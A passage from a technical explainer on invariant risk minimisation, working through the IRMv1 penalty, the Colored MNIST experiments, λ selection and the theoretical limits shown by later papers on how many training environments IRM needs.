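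w_e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The most obvious penalty, the squared distance between w and w_e, can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the features in the three-variable example are X₁ and cX₂, where c scales X₂, and w puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The penalty should push c towards 0, which removes X₂ from the features. But the best weight on cX₂ is proportional to 1/c, because a smaller feature needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction. As c approaches 0, the distance grows without limit. At exactly c = 0, the second feature is always zero, so any weight on it works equally well and the distance drops to 0. Training by small steps would therefore move c away from 0, because the distance falls to 0 only at that single point.

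The fix is to avoid the matrix inverse. The best weights satisfy the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], so the new penalty is the squared difference between the two sides:

‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

This penalty is zero exactly when w is optimal. For the features X₁ and cX₂ it equals c²σ⁴, a parabola in c with its minimum at c = 0. The table gives both penalties for the environment with σ² = 10.

| c | Squared distance to the best weights | Normal-equation penalty |
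|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Replacing the classifier with the number 1

Training can reduce the new penalty without making the predictor any more invariant. If we divide all the features by 100 and multiply the weights by 100, the predictions don't change, but the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000. Training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing this way.

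Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w in advance. In principle, this does not restrict the model, because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the features. If some other classifier would be better, the network can learn features for which the fixed one is best. We could even fix w to be (1, 0, …, 0), which uses only the first feature. It seems odd that one feature should be enough, so they prove a theorem for the case where both the representation and the classifier are linear.

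Let v be the list of weights that a linear predictor puts on the inputs, and let ∇R^e(v) be the gradient of its risk, the list of slopes as each weight changes. Theorem 4 of their paper applies to any risk that is convex and differentiable. It states that v can be split into a linear representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 in every environment e.

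The left-hand side is the slope of the risk at w = 1 when we multiply the whole predictor by a number w. A linear predictor is therefore invariant in this sense if scaling all its predictions slightly up or down would not lower the risk in any environment.

If the classifier is optimal for some representation, no change to its weights lowers the risk. This includes scaling all the weights together, so v must be at right angles to the gradient in every environment. Conversely, suppose v is at right angles to the gradient in every environment. We can then choose a representation that keeps v and discards all the gradient directions. With this representation, the classifier can change only in directions where the risk is flat, and since the risk is convex, the classifier already minimises it.

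So a single feature with a classifier fixed at 1.0 can express every linear invariant predictor. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, prove that this is also true when Φ is nonlinear, as long as the classifier is linear. The network's output then is the feature, and the normal-equation penalty becomes, up to a constant factor, the squared slope of the risk. The slope exists for other losses too, so the final method, IRMv1, minimises the sum over training environments of

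R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖², with the slope taken at w = 1.

For a yes-or-no classifier with cross-entropy loss, the slope is the average of (predicted probability − label) × h, where h is the network's output before it is converted to a probability. The slope is positive if the classifier is overconfident in that environment and negative if it is underconfident.

IRMv1 is easier to satisfy than the original definition, which let w be any function of the features. For example, a representation that always outputs 0 has a slope of zero, even when the average label, and therefore the best constant prediction, differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the error term to rule out this case but left open whether it would rule out other non-invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues later found some that it does not rule out.

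Unlike ordinary linear regression, the method also poses a non-convex optimisation problem. With squared error, each environment's condition confines the weights to an ellipsoid, and the invariant predictors lie where all the ellipsoids meet. The ellipsoids always meet at the useless predictor v = 0 and may also meet in other, separate places, so the result of training can depend on where it starts.

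### The training procedure

IRMv1 needs only a small change to an ordinary training loop:

```
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two random batches, A and B, from e
        error  = average loss of Φ on A and B together
        slopeA = slope at w = 1 of the average loss of w·Φ on A
        slopeB = slope at w = 1 of the average loss of w·Φ on B
        total  = total + error + λ · slopeA · slopeB
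    adjust the parameters of Φ to reduce total
```

The method uses two batches because the square of a noisy slope estimate is too large on average. Suppose the true slope is 0 but a batch gives +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. The square is 0.09 every time, so the network would be penalised for noise. The product of the slopes from two independent batches is 0.09 half the time and −0.09 the other half, which averages to the correct value of 0.

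### The three-variable example under IRMv1

Consider predictors of the form (1 − b)X₁ + bX₂. This family includes the causal rule, with b = 0, and the pooled regression, with b = 15/16. The slope in an environment with noise variance σ² is

2b[(b − 1)σ² + b].

In each environment, the slope is zero at b = 0 and at b = σ²/(σ² + 1), the weight that a regression in that environment alone would give X₂. That weight differs between the two training environments, so only b = 0 gives a slope of zero in both.

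The pooled predictor has a slope of about +0.59 when σ² = 10 and −0.59 when σ² = 20. Its predictions are slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second, and the two slopes cancel in the pooled data. Squaring the slopes before adding them prevents this.

The penalty on these slopes is small compared with the gain in accuracy. The pooled predictor's errors in the two environments add up to 1.875, and its squared slopes add up to 0.69. The causal rule's errors add up to 30, and its penalty is zero. The IRMv1 objective is therefore lower for the causal rule than for the pooled predictor only if λ is above about 41.

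Even then, the causal rule is not the best choice, because the weights don't have to add up to 1. A predictor with a weight of 0.7 on X₁ and 0.5 on X₂ has a total error of 9.2 and squared slopes that add up to only 0.10. The causal rule beats this predictor only when λ exceeds 208. At λ = 10,000, the best predictor still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.12, and halving a weight this small requires a λ roughly eight times as large. In Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a version of this example, the settings amount to λ = 100,000.

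With an unlimited λ, only predictors with a slope of zero in both environments remain. Two linear predictors meet this condition, the causal rule and the one that always outputs 0. The causal rule has a total error of 30 and the other has 60, so IRMv1 selects the causal rule.

### Tests on synthetic data

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of this example, in which X₁ and X₂ each consist of ten numbers. They varied three things, which gave eight set-ups:

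- whether a hidden confounder influenced X₁, Y and X₂
- whether the methods received X₁ and X₂ themselves or a scrambled mixture of them
- whether the noise that differed between environments was in Y or in X₂

The experiment used three training environments with 1,000 samples each, and the standard deviation of the noise was 25 times as large in the most variable environment as in the least. Because the researchers had written the equations, they could compare the learned weights with the true ones. They measured the error in the weights on the causes and the size of the weights on the effects, whose true values are zero.

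IRM came closest to the true weights in all eight set-ups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. ICP often rejects nearly all the variables, giving them a weight of zero, so its estimates were good for the effects, whose true weight is zero, but bad for the causes.

The comparison with ICP is somewhat one-sided, because only one of the eight set-ups meets all of ICP's assumptions. The comparison with ERM is more informative, particularly in the scrambled set-ups, where no method could succeed by selecting inputs. Still, all the relations were linear, and the experiment measured how well each method recovered the weights rather than how well it predicted in a new environment.

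### Colored MNIST

The second test, Colored MNIST, became the standard example for this kind of method. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from the MNIST digits as follows:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with a probability of 25% to get the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, then switch it with a probability that depends on the environment.
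4. Paint the digit in that colour.

The colour does not match the label for 20% of images in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Each training environment has 25,000 images and the test environment has 10,000, according to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021).

By construction, the digit's shape causes the label and the label causes the colour. This is the structure X₁→Y→X₂ from the three-variable example, except that the cause and the effect are now mixed in the same pixels. The effect is again the better predictor in training. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

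Kamath and colleagues work out what ideal versions of the two methods would learn if they recognised every digit perfectly. The table converts their results, which use squared error, into the probability that the label is 1.

| Label suggested by shape | Label suggested by colour | ERM | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 94% | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | 35% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 65% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 6% | 25% |

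A classifier trained with ERM always predicts the label that the colour indicates, and the shape affects only how confident the prediction is, so it would be wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

IRMv1 can tell the two features apart by their slopes. With labels of +1 and −1 and squared error, a predictor that outputs c or −c depending on the colour has a slope of 2c(c − 0.6) in the first training environment and 2c(c − 0.8) in the second, so only c = 0 makes both slopes zero. If the predictor uses the shape instead, the slope is 2c(c − 0.5) in both environments, and c = 0.5 makes both slopes zero. Kamath and colleagues confirm that, with an unlimited λ, IRMv1 selects the predictor based on shape in this problem, though it can select a worse one at other noise levels.

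Arjovsky and colleagues then trained small neural networks on the images and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

The greyscale model receives no colour information, so its accuracy indicates how well this kind of network could do if it ignored colour. IRM came within about six percentage points of that accuracy without anyone specifying which feature to ignore. ERM did far worse than guessing. Its training accuracy was higher than the 85% that colour alone would give, so it had probably also memorised some of the randomly flipped labels.

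IRM still used colour to some extent. A network that used only shape should do about equally well in training and testing, but IRM's accuracy was four points lower in testing. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the three environments were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that there were too few examples at those extremes to detect small differences between environments.

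The 25% label noise is important to this result. Without it, the shape determines the label completely, and *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related method, reports a test accuracy of 91.8% for ERM and 82.2% for IRM. The settings were chosen for the noisy version, so better ones might have helped IRM, but these accuracies fit Eric's argument that ERM does well when the input fully determines the label. In Colored MNIST, the stable feature is also the weaker one, and IRM has the most to offer in such cases.

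The experiment also can't show that IRM finds causes. Kamath and colleagues describe the same data in the opposite order, starting with the label and then choosing a shape that matches it 75% of the time. Because the flips are symmetrical and the two labels are about equally common, this gives practically the same distribution of images and labels. Shape would then be an effect of the label, just as colour is, but IRM would still learn the same predictor, because it detects only that the link between shape and label is stable.

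### Choosing λ and when to stop

In the synthetic tests, Arjovsky and colleagues chose λ using whichever of the three training environments had the most variable noise. For Colored MNIST, they tried 50 random combinations of settings. *Fishr* lists the selected values, which include a λ of about 91,257, applied only from step 190, and a total of 501 training steps. Each step used all 25,000 images from each training environment.

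Kamath and colleagues criticise this search for using test data to help select the IRM model. It chose the combination with the highest minimum accuracy across the two training environments and the test environment. The settings for ERM were arbitrary. IRM is supposed to work in unseen environments, and a developer without data from those environments could not run such a search.

To make a fairer comparison, they trained each method 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test error than ERM, so its advantage in this problem does not come only from the search. But they also found that choosing among the trained networks by their score on the training objective would select a predictor with a notably higher test error than one that outputs 0 for every image. They knew of no principled way to choose λ.

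Choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments doesn't solve the problem, because a network that relies on colour does best on those images. This method would probably set λ to 0 if that were an option. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) used such images to choose λ, but only from four values between 10,000 and 100,000. It also kept the switch at step 190, which came from the original search.

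The timing matters because a large penalty early in training can stop a network from learning anything useful. A network that outputs 0 for every image has no penalty, and one that has just started training may not have found the shape of the digits yet. Training for too long is also risky, because a network that has memorised every training label, including the flipped ones, makes almost no errors in either environment, so both slopes are close to zero whatever features it uses.

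Getting from the ERM solution to the invariant one can also be difficult. In the three-variable example, the sum of squared slopes rises from 0.69 to about 111 halfway along a straight path from the pooled predictor to the causal rule, then falls to zero. An easier route passes through predictors such as the one with weights of 0.7 and 0.5. But in a two-bit problem like the idealised Colored MNIST, *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) found that the path often has to go uphill, and training by small downhill steps does not reliably follow such a path.

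Later researchers simplified the schedule somewhat. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) trained networks with ERM for 400 steps before applying the penalty, and suggested that this can probably replace the more delicate schedules. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) kept the usual 190 rounds of warm-up for large batches, but shortened it to 50 rounds for small batches with no loss of accuracy.

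Later papers continued to rely on test data for their settings. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) tried six lengths of pretraining and five values of λ, and picked the combination that did best on images from the test distribution. *DivIL* (2025) reuses the original λ to all eleven decimal places. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls selection on the test environment the standard for Colored MNIST, and adds that even the ranges of settings came from looking at test performance. Results on this benchmark therefore indicate how well a method can do when labelled examples from the new environment are available for tuning, although anyone who had such examples could also train on them directly.

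## What invariant risk minimisation can guarantee in theory

A developer needs a proof to know how a model will perform in an environment that nobody has sampled, because they can't infer this from a good score in one new environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues divide the argument into two steps. First, if a predictor is invariant in every environment and has a low training error, its error should be low everywhere. Second, if it is invariant across the training environments, then under some conditions it is invariant in every environment. They prove a theorem for the second step in linear models, and most of the later debate is about how far that theorem extends.

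"Every environment" here means every environment in which the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same. These environments may differ in how the inputs arise and, within fixed limits, in the noise in Y. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor that is invariant across all of them uses only the direct causes of Y, so the second step would also justify the claim that IRM finds causes.

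### The theorem for linear models

Theorem 9 of their paper makes these assumptions:

- Y is a weighted sum of some stable variables Z₁, with the same weights in every environment, plus noise that averages zero and is independent of Z₁.
- The d inputs are linear mixtures of Z₁ and other variables Z₂, which may be related to Y in any way.
- Some linear combinations of the inputs recover Z₁.

The data need not be Gaussian, and there need not be a causal graph. The representation Φ is linear too, and its rank r is the number of features it computes that are not combinations of one another. Suppose there are more than

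d − r + d/r

training environments, and they are in "linear general position", a condition explained below. Then a representation of rank r that gives an invariant predictor in the training environments gives one in every environment.

With ten inputs and a rank of 5, the number of environments must exceed 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, so we need at least eight. A rank of 1 requires at least 20, and a rank of 10 requires at least two.

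To see why, let γ be the correct weights on the inputs, v the weights of some candidate predictor, and ε the noise in Y. In each environment, the vector

q_e = E[XXᵀ](v − γ) − E[Xε]

measures how far v is from solving that environment's normal equations. If the final classifier is optimal for the features, Φ must turn q_e into zero. A representation of rank r turns only d − r independent directions into zero. General position means that for any wrong v, the vectors q_e from the training environments point in more than d − r independent directions. Φ can't turn all of them into zero, so every wrong v fails in at least one training environment. Only γ remains, and γ works everywhere.

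Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this condition holds with probability 1 if enough covariance matrices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, so in that sense it is mild. But real environments are not random draws. Random subsets of one shuffled dataset all have the same q_e, apart from sampling noise, so adding more of them never helps. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable makes the environments differ, but it may also destroy the invariance.

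Theorem 9 doesn't cover Colored MNIST. Kamath and colleagues point out that randomly switching a label or a colour is not the same as adding independent noise, and the networks in that test aren't linear. For non-linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each new environment would again rule out some of the wrong predictors, but they could not find a suitable condition and prove that it usually holds. They also thought the theorem overestimated how many environments are needed. In the three-variable example, the formula gives four, but two were enough to find the causal rule.

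### How many environments IRM needs

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) object that Theorem 9 concerns representations of a given rank, but the IRM objective does not control the rank of its solution. The theorem therefore motivates IRM but guarantees nothing about the predictor IRM returns. The number of environments the theorem requires also grows with the number of inputs. Each Colored MNIST image has 392 inputs (14 × 14 pixels in two colours), so with a rank of 10 the formula would require more than 421 environments, if it applied.

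They instead analyse a simple model of classification with unlimited data from each environment:

- The label Y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities everywhere.
- The invariant features are Gaussian, with a mean proportional to Y and the same distribution given Y everywhere.
- The d_e environmental features are also Gaussian with a mean proportional to Y, but their means and variance depend on the environment.
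- The input is a one-to-one function of all these features.

When that function is linear and there are more training environments than environmental features, every invariant predictor that isn't constant ignores the environmental features, except in degenerate cases. When the function is linear but there are no more environments than environmental features, the best solution to the IRM problem uses environmental features, provided the vectors of environmental means are linearly independent.

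A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there is one invariant feature, with mean Y and variance 1, and two environmental features, also with variance 1. The environmental features have means 3Y and Y in the first training environment, and Y and 3Y in the second. Each has a different relation to the label in the two environments, but their sum has mean 4Y and variance 2 in both. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in both, so using the sum satisfies the IRM constraint. If the two labels are equally common, classifying by the sum is right 99.8% of the time, and classifying by the invariant feature is right only 84% of the time, so the predictor with the lowest error relies heavily on the sum. In a new environment where the environmental features have means −3Y and −Y, classifying by the sum is right 0.2% of the time.

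A third training environment, with means of 2Y and 0, would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two features. In general, the d_e weights of a misleading combination have to satisfy one equation per environment. For photographs, d_e could easily be in the hundreds, and few datasets come from that many environments.

Later methods search for the invariant features more directly. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) uses the same Gaussian model with a linear function. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs that have the label 1 in each environment. These averages differ between environments only because of the environmental features, so the algorithm discards the directions in which the averages vary and runs ERM on what remains. It also needs d_e + 1 environments. With only the two environments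 in the example, the averages vary in a single direction, so the algorithm would keep the sum. Its advantage over IRM, which has a non-convex objective, is that each step is a standard calculation that reliably finds the best solution.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares variances and covariances instead of averages, and needs only two environments, as long as the environmental features have different variances in each. If the variance is 1 in one environment and 2 in the other, the spread changes in all the environmental directions at once and in none of the invariant ones. ISR-Cov wouldn't help in the example, where the variance is always 1.

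With more than two labels, each label provides its own set of averages. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) proves that with k labels, about d_e/k + 1 environments are enough. For 100 environmental features and ten labels, that is 11 environments instead of 101. The paper's version for regression still needs d_e + 1.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, let the environmental features be correlated with one another, in a partly random way that differs between environments. In each round, their algorithm takes a fresh group of training environments and keeps the largest set of directions in which the data have the same spread, given the label, throughout the group. A misleading direction that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next. Each round shrinks the number of remaining directions by a constant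 factor, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e. Going from a thousand environmental features to a million roughly doubles the number of environments needed. In the same model, ERM and IRM can fail with up to d_e environments.

ISR-Cov and feature matching achieve these smaller numbers by making stronger assumptions than IRM. Both assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment, and that the spread of the environmental features changes between environments. IRM requires only that the average of Y given the features stay the same across environments. A developer who can't check the stronger assumptions may not be able to rely on the smaller numbers.

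### What the IRMv1 penalty misses

Those counts apply when IRM's constraint is satisfied exactly. In practice, people train with IRMv1, which checks only one slope per environment. Kamath and colleagues show what this check can miss, using a version of Colored MNIST with only two bits of input.

The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ disagrees with Y 10% of the time in every environment. The colour bit X₂ disagrees with Y with probability β, which is 20% in one training environment and 25% in the other. Consider predictors whose output changes sign when both bits do. Two numbers describe such a predictor: its output a when both bits are 1, and its output b when X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1. With squared error, the slope is zero when

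(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are straight-line functions of β. If the equation holds for two values of β it holds for all of them, so further environments of this kind can't rule out any more predictors. There are four solutions:

- a = b = 0, which predicts nothing
- a = b = 0.8, which ignores colour and is the predictor that exact IRM selects
- a = 0.96 and b = 0.29, which relies partly on colour
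- a = 0.29 and b = 0.96, which also relies partly on colour, but in the opposite direction

With an unlimited λ, IRMv1 picks the third of these predictors because it has the lowest training error. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor, including in a test environment where colour is usually misleading.

| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
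| Training, β = 20% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, β = 25% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, β = 90% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 does worse than ERM in the test environment, even though its penalty is zero there too. When both bits are 1, the average label is 0, but the predictor outputs 0.96. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, the average label is 0.98, but the predictor outputs 0.29. The overestimate and the underestimate cancel in the slope. Exact IRM checks the average label for each feature value separately, so it would reject this predictor.

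This failure affects the predictors' confidence but not their accuracy. ERM, exact IRM and IRMv1 all predict the label that the shape suggests, so all three are right 90% of the time in every environment. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on digits coloured in this way, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test error. The failure also depends on the noise, because the two solutions that rely on colour exist only if the shape bit is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original Colored MNIST it is wrong 25% of the time, which is why IRMv1 selects the right predictor there.

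One way to avoid the problem is to drop the restriction to a linear final classifier. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) gives each training environment its own classifier and predicts with the average of these classifiers. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to lower the error in its own environment. At an equilibrium, no change to a single classifier would lower the error in its environment.

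Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria correspond exactly to the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of the permitted classifiers are also permitted. Under this condition, changing one classifier can turn the average into any permitted classifier. If no such change helps in any environment, the average must already be optimal in all of them. The result also holds for many non-linear classifiers, including standard neural networks. But the theorem does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it covers only the training environments. For new environments, they rely on Theorem 9, and therefore on linear models.

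Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, replaces the penalty with the variance of the risk across the training environments, so it favours predictors that do equally well in all of them. This works in the two-bit problem, where the predictor that ignores colour has an error of 0.18 in every environment, and no other predictor of the form considered above has equal errors and a lower average. V-REx fails in the three-variable example because the noise in Y differs between environments. The causal rule has errors of 10 and 20, while the pooled regression has errors of about 0.92 and 0.96, which are both lower and less variable. In the Gaussian model, V-REx needs more than d_e environments, as IRM does.

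The first of the two steps, from invariance everywhere to low error everywhere, can also fail. Kamath and colleagues construct a problem with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, but the average given both inputs varies, so an invariant predictor can use only one of them. X₁ takes its three values equally often in every environment. X₂ is rarely 0 in some environments and almost always 0 in others, and a value of 0 gives no information about the label. If X₂ is rarely 0 in training, exact IRM uses X₂. Half the mean squared error then approaches 0.50 in the worst environment, compared with 0.47 for X₁. The difference is small, but it shows that a stable relation between feature and label doesn't guarantee a stable error.

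### Labels that the features fully determine

Theorem 9 is about regression, where Y is a number. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows that classification is harder. It separates problems by whether the invariant features contain all the information about the label that the input contains. Colored MNIST fails this condition because the colour reflects the final label, including the random flips. Most datasets with human labels probably meet it, since an annotator who sees a clear picture of a cow doesn't need the background. Eric expected ERM to do well on such datasets.

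A classifier can use a spurious feature and still count as invariant. Suppose an invariant feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals it. A spurious feature, also 0 or 1, matches the invariant feature with a probability that varies between environments. A classifier gives the invariant feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0.9, and predicts 1 if the weighted sum is above 0.95. It is right for every combination of these values, so it has zero error and is optimal in every such environment. It therefore counts as invariant, and adding more such environments would not rule it out. But if the spurious feature can be 3 in a new environment, the sum is 2.7 even when the invariant feature is 0, and the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

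Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classification, where the error is the share of wrong labels. If the new environments contain only combinations of features that also occur in training, both ERM and IRM succeed, even if they rely on spurious features. If the spurious features can take new values, both can fail. If the *invariant* features can take new values, and a gap separates the two classes in training, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success, because many boundaries fit through the gap and the training data don't show which is right. Linear regression doesn't have this problem, because enough points determine a line, which also holds outside the training range.

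Their remedy is based on the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what is relevant to the label and as little else as possible. Among the invariant predictors with low error, they choose the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how much information it carries. Suppose the spurious feature copies the invariant one 90% of the time. Using both features then takes about 1.47 bits, while using either one alone takes 1 bit. The spurious feature alone is wrong 10% of the time, so the invariant feature is the lowest-entropy representation that makes no errors.

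Low entropy is not enough by itself. If the label depends on two invariant features and a single spurious feature predicts it better in training, the cheapest representation is the spurious one, and the invariance constraint is needed to reject it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the two principles works for two kinds of problem:

- **Linear classification with fully informative features.** The invariant features must stay within their training range, with a gap between the classes, and the spurious features must be linear functions of the invariant ones plus bounded noise. The spurious features may take new values.
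- **Linear regression with partly informative features.** This needs more than 2d environments in general position, as well as a suitable limit on the training error.

The practical version adds the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 objective as a stand-in for entropy. On a synthetic classification problem of the first kind, with three environments, the combined method made no errors, while ERM was wrong 42% of the time and IRM 45%. With six environments, the combined method was wrong 43% of the time, while ERM with the variance penalty was wrong 2% of the time. The proof applies to the ideal objective, and the practical version doesn't always reach that objective's solution.

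The objection to IRM and ERM is also weaker for ordinary training than for the ideal problem. In the two-feature example, training by small steps eventually reduces the relative weight on the spurious feature to zero, because the usual losses keep falling as the margin grows, even after every label is right. But this reduction is slow. In one calculation, after the same training time, the relative weight had fallen to 0.001 with the variance penalty but was still at least 0.09 under ERM.

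### Non-linear representations

Rosenfeld and colleagues' most serious result is for non-linear representations, which are the reason to use neural networks. They construct a predictor that looks almost perfectly invariant in the training environments but behaves like one trained with ERM in other environments.

In the Gaussian model, the environmental features of examples that share a label and environment form a cloud. When there are many such features, nearly every example lies at about the same distance from the centre of its cloud. The constructed predictor uses only the invariant features for examples inside slightly larger balls around these clouds, and all the features, as ERM does, everywhere else. It differs from the ideal invariant predictor only on the few training examples outside the balls, so its IRM penalty is tiny. It is more accurate than the ideal predictor on those few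 examples, so the objective may even favour it.

Their formulas imply that, with 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, the predictor can differ from the ideal one on fewer than one training example in ten trillion. Suppose there are ten training environments, and the clouds in a new environment are a little over four times as far from every training cloud as a typical example is from the centre of its own cloud. The predictor then matches ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples. If the environmental features also point strongly enough to the wrong label in the new environment, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

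The proof extends to V-REx and similar methods. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no real improvement over ERM in this setting. If the training environments cover the range of possible environments, ERM should do well too, and if they don't, IRM may fail.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the proof supports. The theorem shows that a bad predictor with a nearly perfect score exists, but not that training would find it, and a network might not easily learn to switch features at the edge of a ball. Any method that evaluates predictors only by their behaviour on training data has the same weakness. Still, the theorem means that a low penalty doesn't guarantee a good predictor, and that any guarantee for non-linear IRM has to assume something about how environments vary.

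Kamath and colleagues give one such assumption, which is that a few numerical settings determine each environment, as β does in the two-bit problem, and that the probabilities are analytic functions of these settings. Analytic functions, which include polynomials, are determined everywhere by their values over a small range. Under this assumption, when there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, almost any two environments have the same invariant representations as the whole family. For the weaker condition that IRMv1 uses, their proof requires a continuous range of environments. If the probabilities are merely continuous in the settings, even a continuous range of training environments may not be enough, because the relation can change outside that range.

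Finitely many inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, so almost any pair of environments is enough to detect every unstable grouping. The Gaussian model needs more than d_e environments because continuous features can be combined in infinitely many ways, and some combination may happen to match the training environments.

The most general positive result comes from Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and consider every environment in which Y has the same distribution given X₁. They don't assume linear relations, Gaussian data or a particular causal graph, and Φ and the classifier can be any continuous functions. They prove that an exact solution to the IRM problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk under these conditions:

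- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover all possible values of X₁.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
- The probability density of Y given X₁ is continuous (for regression), or at least two labels are possible for every value of X₁ (for classification).

The first condition is the second step of Arjovsky and colleagues' argument, so the theorem assumes the point in dispute. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found when it holds in their setting. They prove that when it does hold, exact IRM is optimal for a much broader class of models than linear ones. The last condition excludes clear photographs with only one possible label, a case that Ahuja and colleagues had identified as a problem. The theorem also assumes an exact solution, whereas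 the predictor that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed is only nearly invariant, so the two results don't contradict each other. However, anyone training a network on real data can check invariance only approximately.

### Small samples and recent claims

The theorems above assume unlimited data from each environment. With a finite sample, the measured probabilities are always slightly off, and an exact constraint may rule out every useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which the shape bit is wrong 25% of the time. If the measured rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and the rates for colour are off by similar amounts, an unlimited λ leaves only the predictor that always outputs 0. A moderate λ tolerates such errors. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ as the sample grows, but don't determine how quickly.

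Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, studies small samples for a different method, structural risk minimisation, which adds a penalty on the predictor's complexity to ERM. The bound on how much the error in new environments can exceed the training error has two parts. The first shrinks with more data or a stronger penalty. The second is proportional to the average distance between the training and the new distributions, and Zheng notes that training cannot reduce it. This distance ranges from 0 to about 0.83. Above about 0.35, the second part alone exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

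The first part of Zheng's bound also looks far too small. For 100 environments with one example each and a predictor that is right half the time, the paper's formula puts the chance that the measured error is at least five percentage points too high at about e^−5000. The actual chance is 18%, the same as getting at least 55 heads in 100 coin flips. The paper therefore doesn't establish a guarantee for small samples, and its bound would not show that a predictor had learned anything invariant even if the first part were right.

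Some recent work still treats it as settled that IRM recovers causes. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states that, with "sufficient environment diversity", any solution to the IRM problem captures the information in the causal features. The proof cites a Theorem 1 in the IRM paper, which has no theorem with that number. The closest result is Theorem 9, which assumes a linear model and a minimum number of environments, but Fokoué's proposition mentions neither. The proof also equates invariant features with causal ones, although in the Gaussian model the invariant features could equally well be effects of the label.

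The proposition's strength depends on what counts as sufficient diversity. Fokoué describes it as environments that "span the do-distribution", which roughly means covering the possible interventions. If this ensures that every invariance found in training holds everywhere, the proposition is close to the theorem of Toyota and Fukumizu and shares its main assumption. But Fokoué applies it to a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from two hospitals. Two environments are too few for the Gaussian model if there is more than one environmental feature, and the linear theorems don't cover a neural network that classifies X-rays. IRM might still find the anatomical signs of pneumonia in such data, but none of these theorems guarantees that it will.

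## Which invariance fits which causal structure

IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Other methods keep a different relation stable, and researchers use the word "invariance" for all of them. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sort the popular methods by three conditions:

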